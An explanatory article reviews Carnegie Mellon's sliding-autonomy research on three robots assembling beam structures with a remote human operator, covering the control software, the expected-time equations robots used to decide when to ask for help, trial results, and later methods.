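# Sliding autonomy in human-robot assembly teams: the work of Reid Simmons, Sanjiv Singh and their students

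## The robot team and how control passed between human and software

Sliding autonomy lets control of all or part of a task pass between a human and a robot's software while the work is going on. Reid Simmons, Sanjiv Singh and their students at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh studied it from about 1999 to 2007 with a team of three robots that assembled structures from beams. The robots did most of the job under their own software. When a robot got into trouble, or when a person was likely to do a step faster, a remote operator could take over that step and leave everything else running.

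Teleoperation and full autonomy are the simpler arrangements at either end of the range. Under teleoperation, a human operator controls every action of the robots from a distance. Under full autonomy, the robots' software does the whole job and no human can step in. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006), the fullest account of the project, describes teleoperation as generally slower but more reliable, and full autonomy as faster but more likely to fail. The researchers wanted a team that could move between the two and perform better than either.

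Other researchers call the same thing adjustable autonomy, a term that Dorais and colleagues used in a 1998 paper on Mars missions. The Carnegie Mellon group preferred "sliding" because "adjustable" suggested to them that someone sets the level of autonomy before the work begins and leaves it there, whereas in their system it could go back and forth throughout the job.

The idea had precedents. Kortenkamp and colleagues had built software that let an operator intervene when a single fixed robot arm's camera guidance failed, and Fong, Thorpe and Baur had built a robot that asked its operator questions but always carried out the task itself. Sellner and colleagues applied the idea to a team of different kinds of robots and let the operator take over much smaller parts of the work.

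### Why space, and who did the work

The group had in mind structures such as kilometre-wide solar power arrays in orbit, or habitats on Mars. Human labour in such places is scarce and expensive, if it is possible at all. Full autonomy was beyond the robotics of the time, since nobody could foresee and program for everything that might go wrong in an open environment. Teleoperation from Earth was also difficult, because signals take time to travel, each robot needs somebody's attention, and operators see the site only through sensor data. *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Coordinated Teams* (2004), an early paper of the project, adds that results under teleoperation may depend heavily on the operator's skill. The group instead pictured many robot teams, each building its own part of the structure, with a handful of people on Earth to help. NASA funded much of the research.

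Simmons earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at MIT in 1988, with a thesis on debugging faulty plans, and worked on robots that could operate on their own for long periods. Singh worked on outdoor robot perception and on coordination between robots. Their students did much of the sliding-autonomy work. Jonathan Brookshire wrote the first thesis on it, *Enhancing Multi-Robot Coordinated Teams with Sliding Autonomy* (2004). Brennan Sellner, a doctoral student in robotics, developed the calculation a robot uses to decide whether to ask for help. *User Modelling for Principled Sliding Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Sellner, Simmons and Singh, 2005) describes it. Frederik Heger, who came to robotics from mechanical engineering, worked with Singh on predicting how the whole team would perform. In *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* (2006), they did this with Markov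 models, which treat a job as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. Laura Hiatt, a doctoral student in computer science, worked with Sellner on how operators catch up with a robot's situation.

The project's original aim was to get different robots to coordinate closely on tasks that none of them could manage alone, and a human operator was added later, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's page *distributed robot architectures*. In the first assembly task, which *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* (Simmons, Singh and colleagues, 2007) dates to 1999–2003, a crane held a three-metre beam on a cable above two upright supports. A second robot tracked the swinging beam with cameras, and a third caught it and docked it. *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Assembly by Coordinated Teams* (Brookshire, Singh and Simmons, 2004) compares sliding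 autonomy with teleoperation and full autonomy on this task, although the 2007 paper lists sliding autonomy as a novelty of the next one, the square described below.

The later work was called Trestle. The plans on the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *TRESTLE* page include bracing a truss with tensioned cables and wiring it after assembly. Neither job is among the four scenarios that Simmons and colleagues described in 2007, which all consist of attaching beams. The Institute has since marked the project as no longer active.

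### Four beams, four connectors and three robots

From 2003 to 2006 the robots' job was to build a square frame from four beams and four corner connectors, which the papers call nodes. Each connector stood on casters and rolled freely across the floor, roughly imitating conditions in space, where a part drifts off if something pushes it. A robot that tried to push a beam into a connector would therefore push the connector away unless something held it still. The completed square needed eight dockings, one for each end of each beam, with a tolerance of half a centimetre in position and five degrees in angle.

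Each robot had one role, and none could do another's.

The Roving Eye was an older wheeled robot named Xavier that watched through a pair of stereo cameras on a mount that could pan and tilt. These cameras were the robots' only way of locating things around them, so the other two worked from what the Roving Eye reported. The group used a separate robot for this because the beam might block the view of a camera on the robot carrying it. They also simplified the vision problem by sticking bar-code markers on every important object, since they were not studying computer vision.

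The Crane held a connector still by lowering a hollow square frame over its top. The group had added this frame to a RoboCrane, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology design with a platform that can move and tilt in every direction. The Crane was strong enough to resist the push of a beam, and it worked from above, out of the way of the two robots on the floor.

The Mobile Manipulator inserted the beams. It was an arm with five degrees of freedom, mounted on a wheeled base, and was more precise than the Crane but much weaker. It picked up a beam with an electromagnet at the end of the arm, which gripped a metal plate on the beam's underside.

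The robots built the square one side at a time, repeating the same steps for each of the four beams. The Crane braced a connector, and the Mobile Manipulator pushed one end of the beam into it. The Crane and the Roving Eye then moved to the other end, where the Crane braced a second connector while the Mobile Manipulator fitted the beam into it. Once both ends were secure, the Mobile Manipulator let go and drove to the next side to receive another beam.

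### The Syndicate software

The group wrote a control system called Syndicate to coordinate the three robots. In principle, it had three layers for each robot, each handling a different level of detail.

The behavioural layer was the lowest and communicated with the motors and sensors. It could react very quickly because it kept no record of the job's progress. The executive layer above it did keep that record. It held each robot's work as a tree of tasks, with large tasks divided into smaller ones, started them in order, and set up the behavioural layer for the current task. A planning layer at the top was meant to decide which tasks to do and in what order, but the group had still not built it by 2007. The executive layer instead held a fixed list of tasks for the job at hand. If a docking failed, the software could make the robot back off and try again, but it could not look for another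 way to reach the same goal.

Each layer could also communicate with the same layer on another robot, and the assembly depended on this in both of the layers that existed. During docking, the Roving Eye's behavioural layer streamed raw position data to the Mobile Manipulator's, which used it to guide the arm. The executive layers enforced the order of events between robots. For example, the Roving Eye could not leave for the next corner until the Mobile Manipulator had finished docking, because the arm needed the position data until then.

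### Splitting a task into doing and judging

Nearly every task in the executive layer had an action part, which did the task, and a monitoring part, which judged whether it had succeeded or failed. Each part was itself a task, and the human or the software could control either one. The exceptions were tasks high in the tree that only created other tasks.

During docking, the software was good at guiding a beam into a connector. But in the last stage the gap between them was about as small as the error in the Roving Eye's measurements, so the software sometimes could not tell whether the beam had seated. A person watching the video could use other clues to see whether it had seated or stuck. It therefore made sense for the software to keep moving the arm and for the human to tell it when to stop.

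In the visual search the roles were reversed, and the human steered the cameras while the software watched for the marker. When the Roving Eye lost sight of a marker it needed, the software working alone swept the cameras across the scene in a blind grid pattern. A person has some idea of where the Crane or a beam should be and can point the cameras there directly. But a person cannot easily tell whether the vision software has recognised the marker, because a bar code that looks clear on the screen may not yet be readable to the software.

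The search also shows a change of control from start to finish. The executive layer starts the search task, and either then or after a failed attempt, the software works out whether the operator would probably be quicker. If so, it asks for help and assigns the operator the action part of the task. The executive layer then has the behavioural layer switch only the hardware involved, here the pan-and-tilt camera mount, to human control. The software keeps control of the Roving Eye's wheels and the monitoring part of the task. The operator turns the cameras until the vision software detects the marker. The monitoring part then registers success, the mount returns to its previous mode, and the tasks that were waiting for the marker continue.

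This fine division of control is the most distinctive part of the design. An operator who takes over a whole robot also has to do everything the software was doing well. Here, a person could use common sense to help choose where the Roving Eye looked, without having to attend to anything else.

### Who may start a change of control

On the Trestle page, the Robotics Institute lists three ways for a task to reach the operator: somebody assigns it beforehand, the operator steps in, or the system hands it over after a failure. By 2006 the software no longer needed a fixed rule for assigning tasks beforehand or handing them over after a failure. It compared its own record with the particular operator's when a task began and again when an attempt failed. The group built two modes to find out whether the operator should also be free to step in uninvited.

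In system-initiative mode the human acts only when the robots request help, and cannot interrupt them. Sellner and colleagues meant it for an operator who has other work, perhaps supervising other robot teams, and does not follow what this team is doing. They expected it to suit situations where operators are scarce and the software detects its own errors reasonably well. The second condition matters because a robot that fails without detecting the failure sends no request, and in this mode nobody else is in a position to notice.

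In mixed-initiative mode the robots can still ask for help, but the human can also take over the action part, the monitoring part or both at any time. An operator may then catch a mistake before it becomes irreparable, but this extra freedom helps only if the operator is watching.

### What a team adds to the problem

Most earlier work on sliding autonomy involved one person and one robot. A person watching a single robot can generally see when it is struggling and take over, so the robot has little need for a way to ask for help. With several robots or several teams, the person can no longer count on noticing, and Sellner and colleagues traced three difficulties to this change.

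The robots have to decide when to ask for help, because waiting for the operator to notice a problem is no longer safe. Asking at every small setback would waste the operator's time, so the software has to estimate whether it or the operator would do better on the next attempt.

When called, the operator has to regain situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening around the robot and what has gone wrong. An operator can usually remember how things stood when minding one robot, but probably not after helping two others in the meantime. The group therefore replayed the last few seconds of video and sensor data along with the request for help.

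The third difficulty is keeping the rest of the team coordinated while a human controls one robot. The robots' tasks depended on one another at almost every step. Stopping the other two whenever an operator took over the third would lose much of the benefit of having a team, but if they carried on as before, they might act on outdated information.

The group handled this by keeping the monitoring running while a person controlled a robot. If the operator is bracing a connector with the Crane, the Roving Eye still tracks the Crane's position, as it would under software control. It detects when the frame is down over the connector, so nobody has to press a button to report it. The next steps are automatic. The Mobile Manipulator approaches with the beam, the Roving Eye shifts to tracking the beam's tip, and the Crane stays in place to hold the connector. The other two robots act the same way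 whether the operator or the software did the bracing.

The operator can carry out a task in many ways, because the monitoring mostly checks for the finished result. The operator can lower the Crane slowly or fast, from the left or the right, even with two false starts, and the team will continue from there. But Sellner and colleagues write that the system loses coordination if the operator changes the job itself by doing another task first, undoing earlier work, or altering the plan.

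The reason is that the software has no planner. An operator who has taken over the Mobile Manipulator to dock a beam might decide that the previous joint is crooked and pull it apart to redo later. The docking task's monitor checks whether the current beam has gone into its connector. Once it has, the executive layer moves to the next item on its fixed list, which has no entry for repairing a completed joint. To handle the change, the software would have to recognise what the operator was doing, infer why, and plan a new sequence from the altered structure. Sellner and colleagues listed abilities of this kind as open research questions.

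### Getting control back

The same weakness appears at the end of a takeover. Simmons and colleagues state that the system assumed the human had completed the task and then returned control at once. The system tracked the operator's progress so that the software could resume with an accurate picture of the task, but this worked only if the operator had at least roughly followed the plan.

They acknowledged that the assumption was unsafe and gave three ways it could fail. The operator may have given up, gone on to tasks beyond the one assigned, or completed the task in a way that breaks a condition the software's next steps rely on. The last case seems the most awkward, because a check for completion could well pass. They wrote that, before resuming, a robust system would have to watch what the operator does, infer what the operator intends and establish how far the work has got.

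In 2007, Simmons and colleagues planned to reduce the need for takeovers by letting the operator give advice. At the time, an operator who wanted to change how the robots did something had to take control and do it by hand. Under the plan, the operator could tell a robot to use a different connector, or tell the team to build the left side before the right, and leave the software to carry it out. Giving such advice takes seconds, so the operator would be free to serve more teams. Because the software would have to reorder its own work, the group intended to build a planner based on ASPEN, an existing planning and scheduling system for space missions. They hoped it would also provide better ways of recovering from failure than retrying the same step.

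Assembling a square takes little planning, so the group designed a larger structure for the planner, a three-by-three grid of connectors with tolerances of one or two millimetres. It had 12 beams and required 24 dockings, compared with four beams and eight dockings for the square. The grid was larger than the area the Crane could reach, so the robots might not always have room to get to every part of it, and the software would have to manage space as well as the order of work. By the time of the 2007 paper, the group could assemble the new parts, but the planner and the advice were still in development.

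The other plan brought the work closer to actual space hardware. With the Space Systems Laboratory of the University of Maryland, the group set out to have Ranger, a four-armed robot, assemble a structure called EASE in a water tank that simulates weightlessness. EASE is an upside-down tetrahedron of six beams and four connectors. Astronauts had assembled it several times in the Space Shuttle's cargo bay to test human assembly in orbit, so there was a record of people building it, which there was not for the laboratory square. By 2007 the group's software had made Ranger's arms grasp objects, but the project had not yet reached assembly or sliding autonomy.

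### From one operator to several

All of this work assumed a single remote operator helping robots that did the physical work. In *Sliding Autonomy for Peer-To-Peer Human-Robot Teams*, Dias, Kannan and colleagues (2008), also at Carnegie Mellon, considered teams in which several humans and several robots work together as peers. They named six capabilities such teams need. Three of them, requesting help, maintaining coordination and establishing situational awareness, are the assembly team's three problems under slightly different names. The other three are interaction at different levels of granularity, setting priorities among team members, and learning from interactions. In *Mission Accomplished*, a later paper on sliding autonomy for search and rescue, Tang, Ito and Stodart trace the list to Sellner and colleagues and to a 2003 paper by Bruemmer and Walton on tools for mixed teams.

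Two of the additions had precursors in the assembly work. The split between action and monitoring was already a form of granularity, and the software's record of each operator, updated during the work, was a limited form of learning. The assembly work had no priorities among people, because with one operator the robots never had to choose whom to ask. Dias and colleagues tried their ideas on a treasure hunt carried out by humans and robots together. They presented the results in their technical report of April 2008 as showing the importance of the six capabilities, but in the conference version that July they claimed this for "several" of them.

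## How a robot calculated when to ask for help

At the start of each task, and after each failed attempt, the software predicted how long the task would take to finish if the robot made the next attempt and how long if the operator did. It assigned the attempt to whichever had the shorter predicted time, and if that was the operator, the robot asked for help. The calculation was the same in system-initiative and mixed-initiative modes.

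Sellner and colleagues kept records of how the software and each operator had done on each task, and used them to calculate when the robot should ask for help. A fixed rule, such as having the robot try twice and then call the operator, would have been easier to write, but they rejected such rules because none can cover every exceptional case. Two attempts may be too many when a robot rarely recovers from a first failure, and too few when the only operator on hand is slow.

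### The expected time of a task

A prediction has to allow for failure, because a failed attempt leads to another attempt, which may fail as well. Sellner and colleagues pictured the possibilities as a tree. Every attempt has a branch for success, where the task ends, and a branch for failure, where the choice between robot and human comes up again. Four equations add up the time along the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is. In shortened notation they are:

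(1) T(i, j) = the smaller of R(i, j) and H(i, j)

(2) R(i, j) = p(i) × s(i) + [1 − p(i)] × [f(i) + T(i + 1, j)]

(3) p(n + 1) = 1

(4) s(n + 1) = s(n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i and j | How many attempts at this task the robot (i) and the human (j) have already failed |
| T(i, j) | Expected time from now until someone completes the task |
| R(i, j) and H(i, j) | The same expected time if the robot (R) or the human (H) makes the next attempt |
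| p(i) | Probability that the robot's next attempt succeeds, after i failures |
| s(i) | Average length of the robot's successful attempts after i failures |
| f(i) | Average length of the robot's failed attempts after i failures |
| n | The largest number of earlier robot failures on record |

Equation (1) gives the decision, and equation (2) gives the robot's side of the comparison. An attempt by the robot takes the usual time of a success if it succeeds, or the usual time of a failure plus the time for everything that follows, which may include a call to the operator. The equation for the human has the same form but uses the human's record.

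In theory, the attempts could fail indefinitely, but the records cover only a limited number of them. Equations (3) and (4) therefore assume that the first attempt beyond the data will succeed and take as long as a success at the last recorded stage.

The software sorted its records by the number of earlier failures because, on this job, one failure was a good sign that another would follow. Sorting also made the average times more meaningful. The times for all attempts at a task formed several clusters, so their mean could fall between clusters, at a time that hardly any attempt took. After sorting, the times in each group formed roughly a single cluster.

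The records also listed successes and failures separately, since failures often took much longer. The Roving Eye's visual search, for example, stopped when the cameras found the marker, so it failed only after going through the whole pattern.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose the robot's record for a task looks like this:

| Robot's attempt | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails |
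|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 60 s | 120 s |
| Second | 0.4 | 80 s | 150 s |
| Third (no data) | assumed 1 | assumed 80 s | – |

The operator always succeeds and takes 110 s. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the tree.

Under the model's assumptions, a robot that has failed twice will succeed in another 80 s. This is less than the operator's 110 s, so T is 80 s. After one failure, the robot's expected time is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (150 + 80) = 170 s. The operator's is 110 s, so the robot asks for help. At the start, the robot's expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (120 + 110) = 94 s, where 110 is the operator's time after the robot fails. This is less than the operator's 110 s, so the robot tries once before asking for help.

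Without an operator, the robot's expected time from the start would be 106 s. The operator takes longer than that but still saves the team 12 s on average, because the robot calls for help only when its own attempt has gone wrong.

If the operator takes h seconds, letting the robot try first takes an average of 72 + 0.2h seconds, which equals h when h is 90. The robot therefore hands the task over immediately to any operator faster than 90 s. If the operator takes between 90 and 170 s, the robot tries first and calls for help after one failure. If the operator takes longer than 170 s, the robot makes a second attempt after the first fails.

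The optimistic assumption in equations (3) and (4) can distort the result. Sellner and colleagues argue that its effect is minimal with a reasonable amount of data, since a run of failures long enough to pass the end of the records is unlikely. Here the records are short, and a robot that kept trying would pass the end of them 12% of the time. This is enough to change the decision when the operator takes 200 s. After one failure, the robot's expected time under the model is 170 s, so it tries again. If its later attempts were no better than its second, its expected time would be 242 s and it should ask for help.

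### Predicting an operator who is still learning

The human side of the comparison comes from the user model, which records each operator's times and successes on each task. The group entered the first data from teleoperated runs, and the software added more during later work. The same robot could therefore call one operator but not another for the same problem, and its decision about whether to call a particular operator could change during a run. The group also wanted the model to include the time an operator needs to get oriented after a call, which they measured in a separate experiment.

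For a practised operator, the average time of past attempts predicts the next fairly well. A novice is still getting faster, so an average that includes the first attempts overestimates the next time. Sellner and colleagues had already run experiments with users, reported in 2005, to find out how times improve with practice. A logarithmic curve predicted the next attempt better than a straight line, an exponential or a quadratic. On such a curve, times fall steeply at first and then more gradually, and each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by the same number of seconds. In another invented example, an operator who needs 200 s on the first attempt and 179 s on the second would need about 158 s on the fourth and 138 s on the eighth.

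For novices, the software used the next point on the curve as the operator's expected time, because the group saw no clear way to predict the length of successes and failures separately while someone was learning. A person's times cannot keep falling forever as a logarithmic curve does, so once an operator's times had levelled off, generally after 15 to 20 attempts at a task, the software treated the operator as an expert and used fixed averages from the levelled-off attempts. It counted attempts separately for each task, so an operator could be an expert at docking and a novice at bracing connectors.

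The 2006 paper does not discuss the difficulty this creates with slow beginners. In the worked example, the robot would not call an operator with a predicted time of 200 s until it had failed at least twice. Such an operator gets little practice through requests, and their record hardly changes. The teleoperated runs help because they give everyone some practice, and the software some data, before it starts to choose.

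### Time limits

The equations depend on someone noticing that an attempt has failed. Some failures are physical: the Roving Eye finishes its search without finding every marker it needs, or a beam wedges against a connector at such an angle that the arm has to back off and start again. Sellner and colleagues added a second kind, in which an attempt simply runs on too long. The limit was generally

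time limit = m + c × σ

where m is the average length of past attempts by whoever is in control, σ measures how widely those attempts vary, and c is a number the designers can tune. The paper calls σ the variance, but a standard deviation would make more sense, since a variance is in seconds squared and cannot be added to a time. If an operator averages 110 s with a standard deviation of 20 s, and c is 2, the limit is 150 s.

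Time limits applied to the robot as well, but they mattered most for people. Operators rarely, if ever, gave up control voluntarily, so the time limit was the main way the software could get it back. Each operator's limit was based on their own record, so slow or erratic operators got more time. Exceeding the limit counted as a failure by the human and triggered a new comparison, which could still favor the operator.

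### Where the records mislead

Sellner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator had no effective way to hand a task back. When the operator gives up, the software compares the two predictions again, very likely reaches the same answer and returns the task. The operator in the worked example has no failures on record, so the prediction from the human versions of equations (3) and (4) is still certain success in 110 s after the operator gives up. The robot's is still 170 s, so the task comes straight back. Unless the two predictions are close, it takes many such exchanges to change the decision. In mixed-initiative mode, the operator can therefore take over any task but cannot get rid of one. The researchers considered letting the operator order the software to make the next attempt, or declare a complete unwillingness to do the task. Either would let a person overrule the records.

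Those records also overstate the speed of whoever finishes a nearly complete task. Suppose the robot pushes a beam almost all the way into a connector before it jams, and the operator frees it and finishes the docking in 15 s. The software records a failure for the robot and a 15-second success for the operator, because it starts timing a new attempt when control changes hands. Since the operator has not failed, the software groups the 15 s with the times for dockings that the operator did from the beginning. Its next prediction of the operator's time for a whole docking is then too low, and it may hand over work that the robot would do faster. The same error can favour the robot when it takes over from a person.

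As a remedy, Sellner and colleagues suggest grouping each party's times by how many times the robot and the operator had each already failed at the task. The 15 s would then go into a group for tasks on which the robot had already failed once. This should help, but it leaves less data in each group, because with up to two earlier failures by each party, three groups become nine. It also treats a robot that jammed at the last moment the same as one that failed immediately, although they leave the operator very different amounts of work.

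The other weakness they admit is that the software did not track the operator's workload. Each robot's estimate was based on help starting immediately, so several robots could call the same person at once and then have to wait their turn. The researchers' solution was to keep a list of the tasks already waiting for the operator and add the time needed to finish them to the human's time in the comparison. In the worked example, asking for help after one failure saves the robot an expected 60 s. If the operator is already busy with something that will take another 70 s, the robot should try again itself. The group also planned to add robots with overlapping abilities, which could ask each other for help instead of the operator.

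How often robots need the operator at the same time depends on how much help each one needs. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn with occasional human intervention, estimates from measurements of a single robot that ten such robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These are averages, and as the paper points out, they don't set an upper limit on how many robots call at once or how long they wait.

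A robot can use the waiting time to decide whether to join the queue, but this doesn't settle which robot the operator should help first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) summarises three methods that later researchers developed for this problem. Dahiya and colleagues (2022) worked out when priority scores for each robot can be used to allocate the operator's help. Cai and colleagues (2022) scheduled help in advance, assuming that the time for each task is known with and without assistance. Costen and colleagues (2024) used a bidding system that weighs the immediate benefit of help against what the team would learn about the operator's ability. This system can give a robot a reason to call the slow beginner whom the Carnegie Mellon calculation would pass over.

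### What a comparison of times leaves out

The equations minimise only time. A failure counts only as lost time, because equation (2) always continues to another attempt and the model has no branch in which a robot breaks a part or damages the structure beyond repair. A robot would therefore choose a slightly faster option even if it carried a serious risk of damage.

The calculation also gives no separate weight to the operator's time. In the worked example, an operator who takes 89 s gets the task at once, although letting the robot try first would delay the job by less than a second on average. The robot would then need the operator only one time in five, which would reduce the operator's average time per task from 89 s to about 18 s. Saving less than a second this way is a poor trade for a project that hoped a handful of people could look after many robot teams.

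Sellner and colleagues called their method a cost-benefit analysis in their 2005 paper, but their 2006 version compared only times. They had considered a full cost model covering wages, hardware, the running costs of human and software control, and repairs. Its form would depend on the job, and they left it for future work.

### Heger and Singh's model of the whole team

The calculation also covers only one task at a time, although a delay to one robot can hold up the others. Heger and Singh studied the team as a whole with their Markov models, in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state. A state might be a beam waiting for its second docking, which could lead to a completed joint or to a failure that needs attention. One can calculate how likely the whole job is to succeed from the chances of the individual moves between states.

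A small change in the reliability of each step can greatly affect how often a long job succeeds. To use invented figures again, if each of the square's eight dockings succeeded 95% of the time, and one failure ruined the structure, the team would complete about 66% of its squares. At 98% per docking, it would complete about 85%.

Heger and Singh wanted to model how the robots' abilities, the operator's abilities and the team's performance depend on one another, and to predict that performance. Such a model can help a designer judge whether improving the robots or training the operator would be more useful. Heger and Singh reported that their trial results supported the model.

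### Later methods for deciding when to ask

The Carnegie Mellon software could ask for help only when a task began or an attempt failed, and it based its predictions on averages. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to decide continually whether to ask for help as it searches unfamiliar ground. A remote operator can help by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. At each step, the software uses the robot's recent movement, the area it has covered, the obstacles around it and its recent interactions with the operator to decide whether to carry on or send an alert.

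The researchers trained the software on records of 134 simulated missions using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. It estimates the total future reward of each choice and picks the one with the higher estimate. During training, it also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much would follow if a person stepped in. It measures progress by newly explored area, whereas Sellner and colleagues estimated the time to complete a defined task. Exploration has no obvious end point, so progress is the more natural measure.

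Twenty people tried the system with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, while also checking objects the robot had detected. For comparison, they also used a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 s or had explored nothing new for 10 s. The trained software sent an average of 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 for the rule. The robot covered 678 square metres with the software and 596 with the rule, and people rated their workload slightly lower with the software. This supports Sellner and colleagues' view that a fixed rule is a poor way to decide when to ask for help, although the study did not compare the software with a calculation like theirs.

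Some of the old problems remain. Jiang and colleagues score an intervention by the progress that follows it, which could give the operator credit for progress the robot would have made anyway. They checked for this by replaying 40 situations in simulation with and without help, and found that help added 7.7 square metres on average. When an alert is useful, the scoring still doesn't account for the operator's time. An alert that leads to progress earns between 6 and 11 points, while an ordinary step of progress earns 1. The software also stops learning after training, whereas the Carnegie Mellon user model kept adjusting to the person at the controls. Jiang and colleagues leave such adjustment, and the case of several robots competing for one operator, to future work.

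*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) covers teams with several operators, some remote and some on site. When a robot fails, the software chooses whom to call based on how urgent the failure is, how well each person has handled earlier failures, and how much work each already has. It updates its estimate of each operator's abilities as they work, much as the Carnegie Mellon user model did, but it estimates only how well each person suits the failure, not whether the robot could recover faster alone.

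## Trials of four ways to share control

In their trials with the suspended beam, Brookshire and colleagues tested a single form of sliding autonomy, in which the operator could step in at any time. The group's 2006 trial used the square and tested four ways of working, which were teleoperation, full autonomy and two forms of sliding autonomy, called system-initiative and mixed-initiative. The unit in this trial was the assembly of one beam, or one side of the square.

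### The 2006 trial

Sellner and colleagues wanted operators who did not know the project, but after 14 hours of training the novices were still three times slower than experts. The researchers needed people roughly as fast as the software, because it would seldom request help from anyone much slower. They used two project members instead.

Each of the two operators did 12 runs by teleoperation, 16 in system-initiative mode and 20 in mixed-initiative mode, in random order. The robots also did 24 runs under full autonomy, which brought the total to 120. An earlier pilot had found no difference in time between the sides of the square, so the researchers treated every side as the same task.

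The operator sat facing away from the robots and saw only the picture from one of the Roving Eye's cameras and a computer drawing of the objects' positions, which supplied the depth missing from the picture. The controller was a Space Mouse, a puck-like knob that the operator pushes, pulls and twists to command movement in six degrees of freedom. After each run, the operator rated the workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, effort and frustration.

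In system-initiative mode, the researchers switched off the screen and the video and gave the operator another task. A sound was the operator's only signal that a robot needed help. In mixed-initiative mode, the operator had no other task and watched the robots throughout, with instructions to take over whenever a person could finish a step faster than the software.

These conditions resemble the situations for which the group designed the two modes, but one operator could both see and interrupt, while the other could do neither. If the modes give different results, the trial cannot separate the effect of being allowed to interrupt from the effect of watching. A further condition, in which the operator could watch the screen but not interrupt, would have separated the two.

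Teleoperators also had to record by hand which step was under way, whereas the software timed each step automatically in the other modes. This may have added a little time and effort, but hardly enough to explain why teleoperation was several minutes slower.

Teleoperation took between 729 and 911 seconds on average, depending on the user. All the other averages fell between 437 and 492 seconds, with full autonomy at the fast end at 7.3 minutes, or about 438 seconds. The operators' help therefore added little time, but it did not make the successful runs noticeably faster either.

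The fastest run, under full autonomy, took just over 300 seconds. Many of User 1's teleoperated runs took more than 800 seconds, much longer than the slowest run in any mode that used the robots' software. The times formed clusters, with smooth runs in the fastest cluster and runs with more errors or near-failures in the slower ones, so much of the variation came from recovering when something went wrong.

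Full autonomy had the lowest success rate, at 75%, followed by the system-initiative mode, the mixed-initiative mode, and teleoperation, which averaged 96%. Operators never gave up on a teleoperated run, and those runs failed only when the robots and parts reached a state from which nobody could continue. Operators' workload was about twice as high under teleoperation as under sliding autonomy.

### Three results that went against expectation

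Sellner and colleagues had expected the operator's workload to be lowest in system-initiative mode, since the operator works only when called. User 1 reported a low workload, but User 2 reported a high one and found the mode frustrating.

The researchers explain that the software gives a fast operator many tasks, so a skilled person may return to the other work and be called again almost at once. It rarely calls a slow operator, who may find this restful or may resent being on call with nothing to do. The researchers thought constant interruption probably caused User 2's score, and noted that the questionnaire does not measure boredom or interruption well.

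User 1 was slower on average in mixed-initiative mode than in system-initiative mode, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sellner and colleagues suspected that this user was overeager and took over steps that the software would have done faster. The instruction to step in at every opportunity probably encouraged this. A robot compares the recorded times of the software and the operator before it asks for help, but an operator who steps in uninvited relies on an impression of who is faster.

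User 1's success rate in system-initiative mode was no better than that of full autonomy, at most 12 successes in 16 runs. When the software does not detect a failure, it does not call the human, so the run fails just as it would with no human on the team. User 1's runs are an exception to the researchers' claim, elsewhere in the paper, that any amount of human involvement made the system more reliable.

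### Which mode suits which operator

Sellner and colleagues recommend system-initiative mode when the software is about as skilled as the operator, can do much of the job alone, and reliably detects its own errors. The operator can then do other work between requests for help. They argue that having a few people look after many robot teams is worth a slightly lower success rate on each.

The same argument applies to weaker operators, but the software has to be better because they can't contribute as much. The researchers often prefer mixed-initiative mode for very skilled operators. The software would call these operators continually, and switching rapidly between teams doing different jobs would confuse and tire them more than it would help any team. The researchers also recommend mixed-initiative mode for every operator if the software misses most of its own failures, since somebody then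 has to watch for them.

The recommendation about error detection is the best supported. It follows from how system-initiative mode works, and User 1's results are consistent with it. The advice about many teams is an extrapolation, because each operator in the trial helped only one team.

The advice for skilled operators rests largely on User 2's frustration. Sellner and colleagues say that mixed-initiative mode gives these operators more control over their workload, even though the requests for help are the same. But that extra control is limited to acting before a request comes, which may make the work less jarring. The operator could not effectively refuse a task, because the software would usually hand it straight back.

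### How much the numbers can support

The evidence that teleoperation was slower than the other modes is convincing. Both users were slower with it, and even the faster user took about 50% longer than the slowest average in any other mode. Calculations that are not in the paper show that the evidence on reliability is much weaker.

The percentages for 2006 correspond to 18 successes in 24 runs under full autonomy and 23 in 24 under teleoperation. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.10. If the two modes were equally reliable, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually require one in twenty or less. The group would have needed about 50 runs in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 75% and 96%.

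Even these calculations are optimistic, since they treat every run as independent. Two people who had helped build the system performed all the teleoperated runs in 2006. More runs by the same two would measure their performance more precisely but would reveal little about how other operators would do.

It is still quite plausible that people made the team more reliable. An operator can see a jammed beam that the software fails to detect, and success rates mostly rose with human involvement, as the researchers had predicted. The trial is too small to show how large the benefit is or to rank the two sliding modes.

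The 75% success rate for full autonomy comes from 18 successes in 24 runs, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 53% and 90% (a 95% confidence interval). The benefit of adding a person depends heavily on where in that range it falls. If the robots alone had a true success rate of 90%, teleoperation's 96% would be a modest gain.

The gap is wider over a whole square. If the four sides succeed or fail independently, the team would complete about 32% of its squares at a success rate of 75% per side, and about 85% at 96%. The sides may not be independent, because a slightly crooked first joint could make the later ones harder.

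The researchers also left failed runs out of the time and workload figures, which favours the modes that fail more often because their wasted time isn't counted. If every failure took as long as a normal run and the team then had to start that side again, full autonomy would need 438 ÷ 0.75 = 584 seconds for each completed side. Teleoperation would still be slower, at about 760 seconds even with the faster user's average. But a sliding mode that took 492 seconds and succeeded a hypothetical 90% of the time would need only 547 seconds, less than full autonomy. Counting the failures could therefore show a gain in speed from sliding autonomy that doesn't appear in the published averages.

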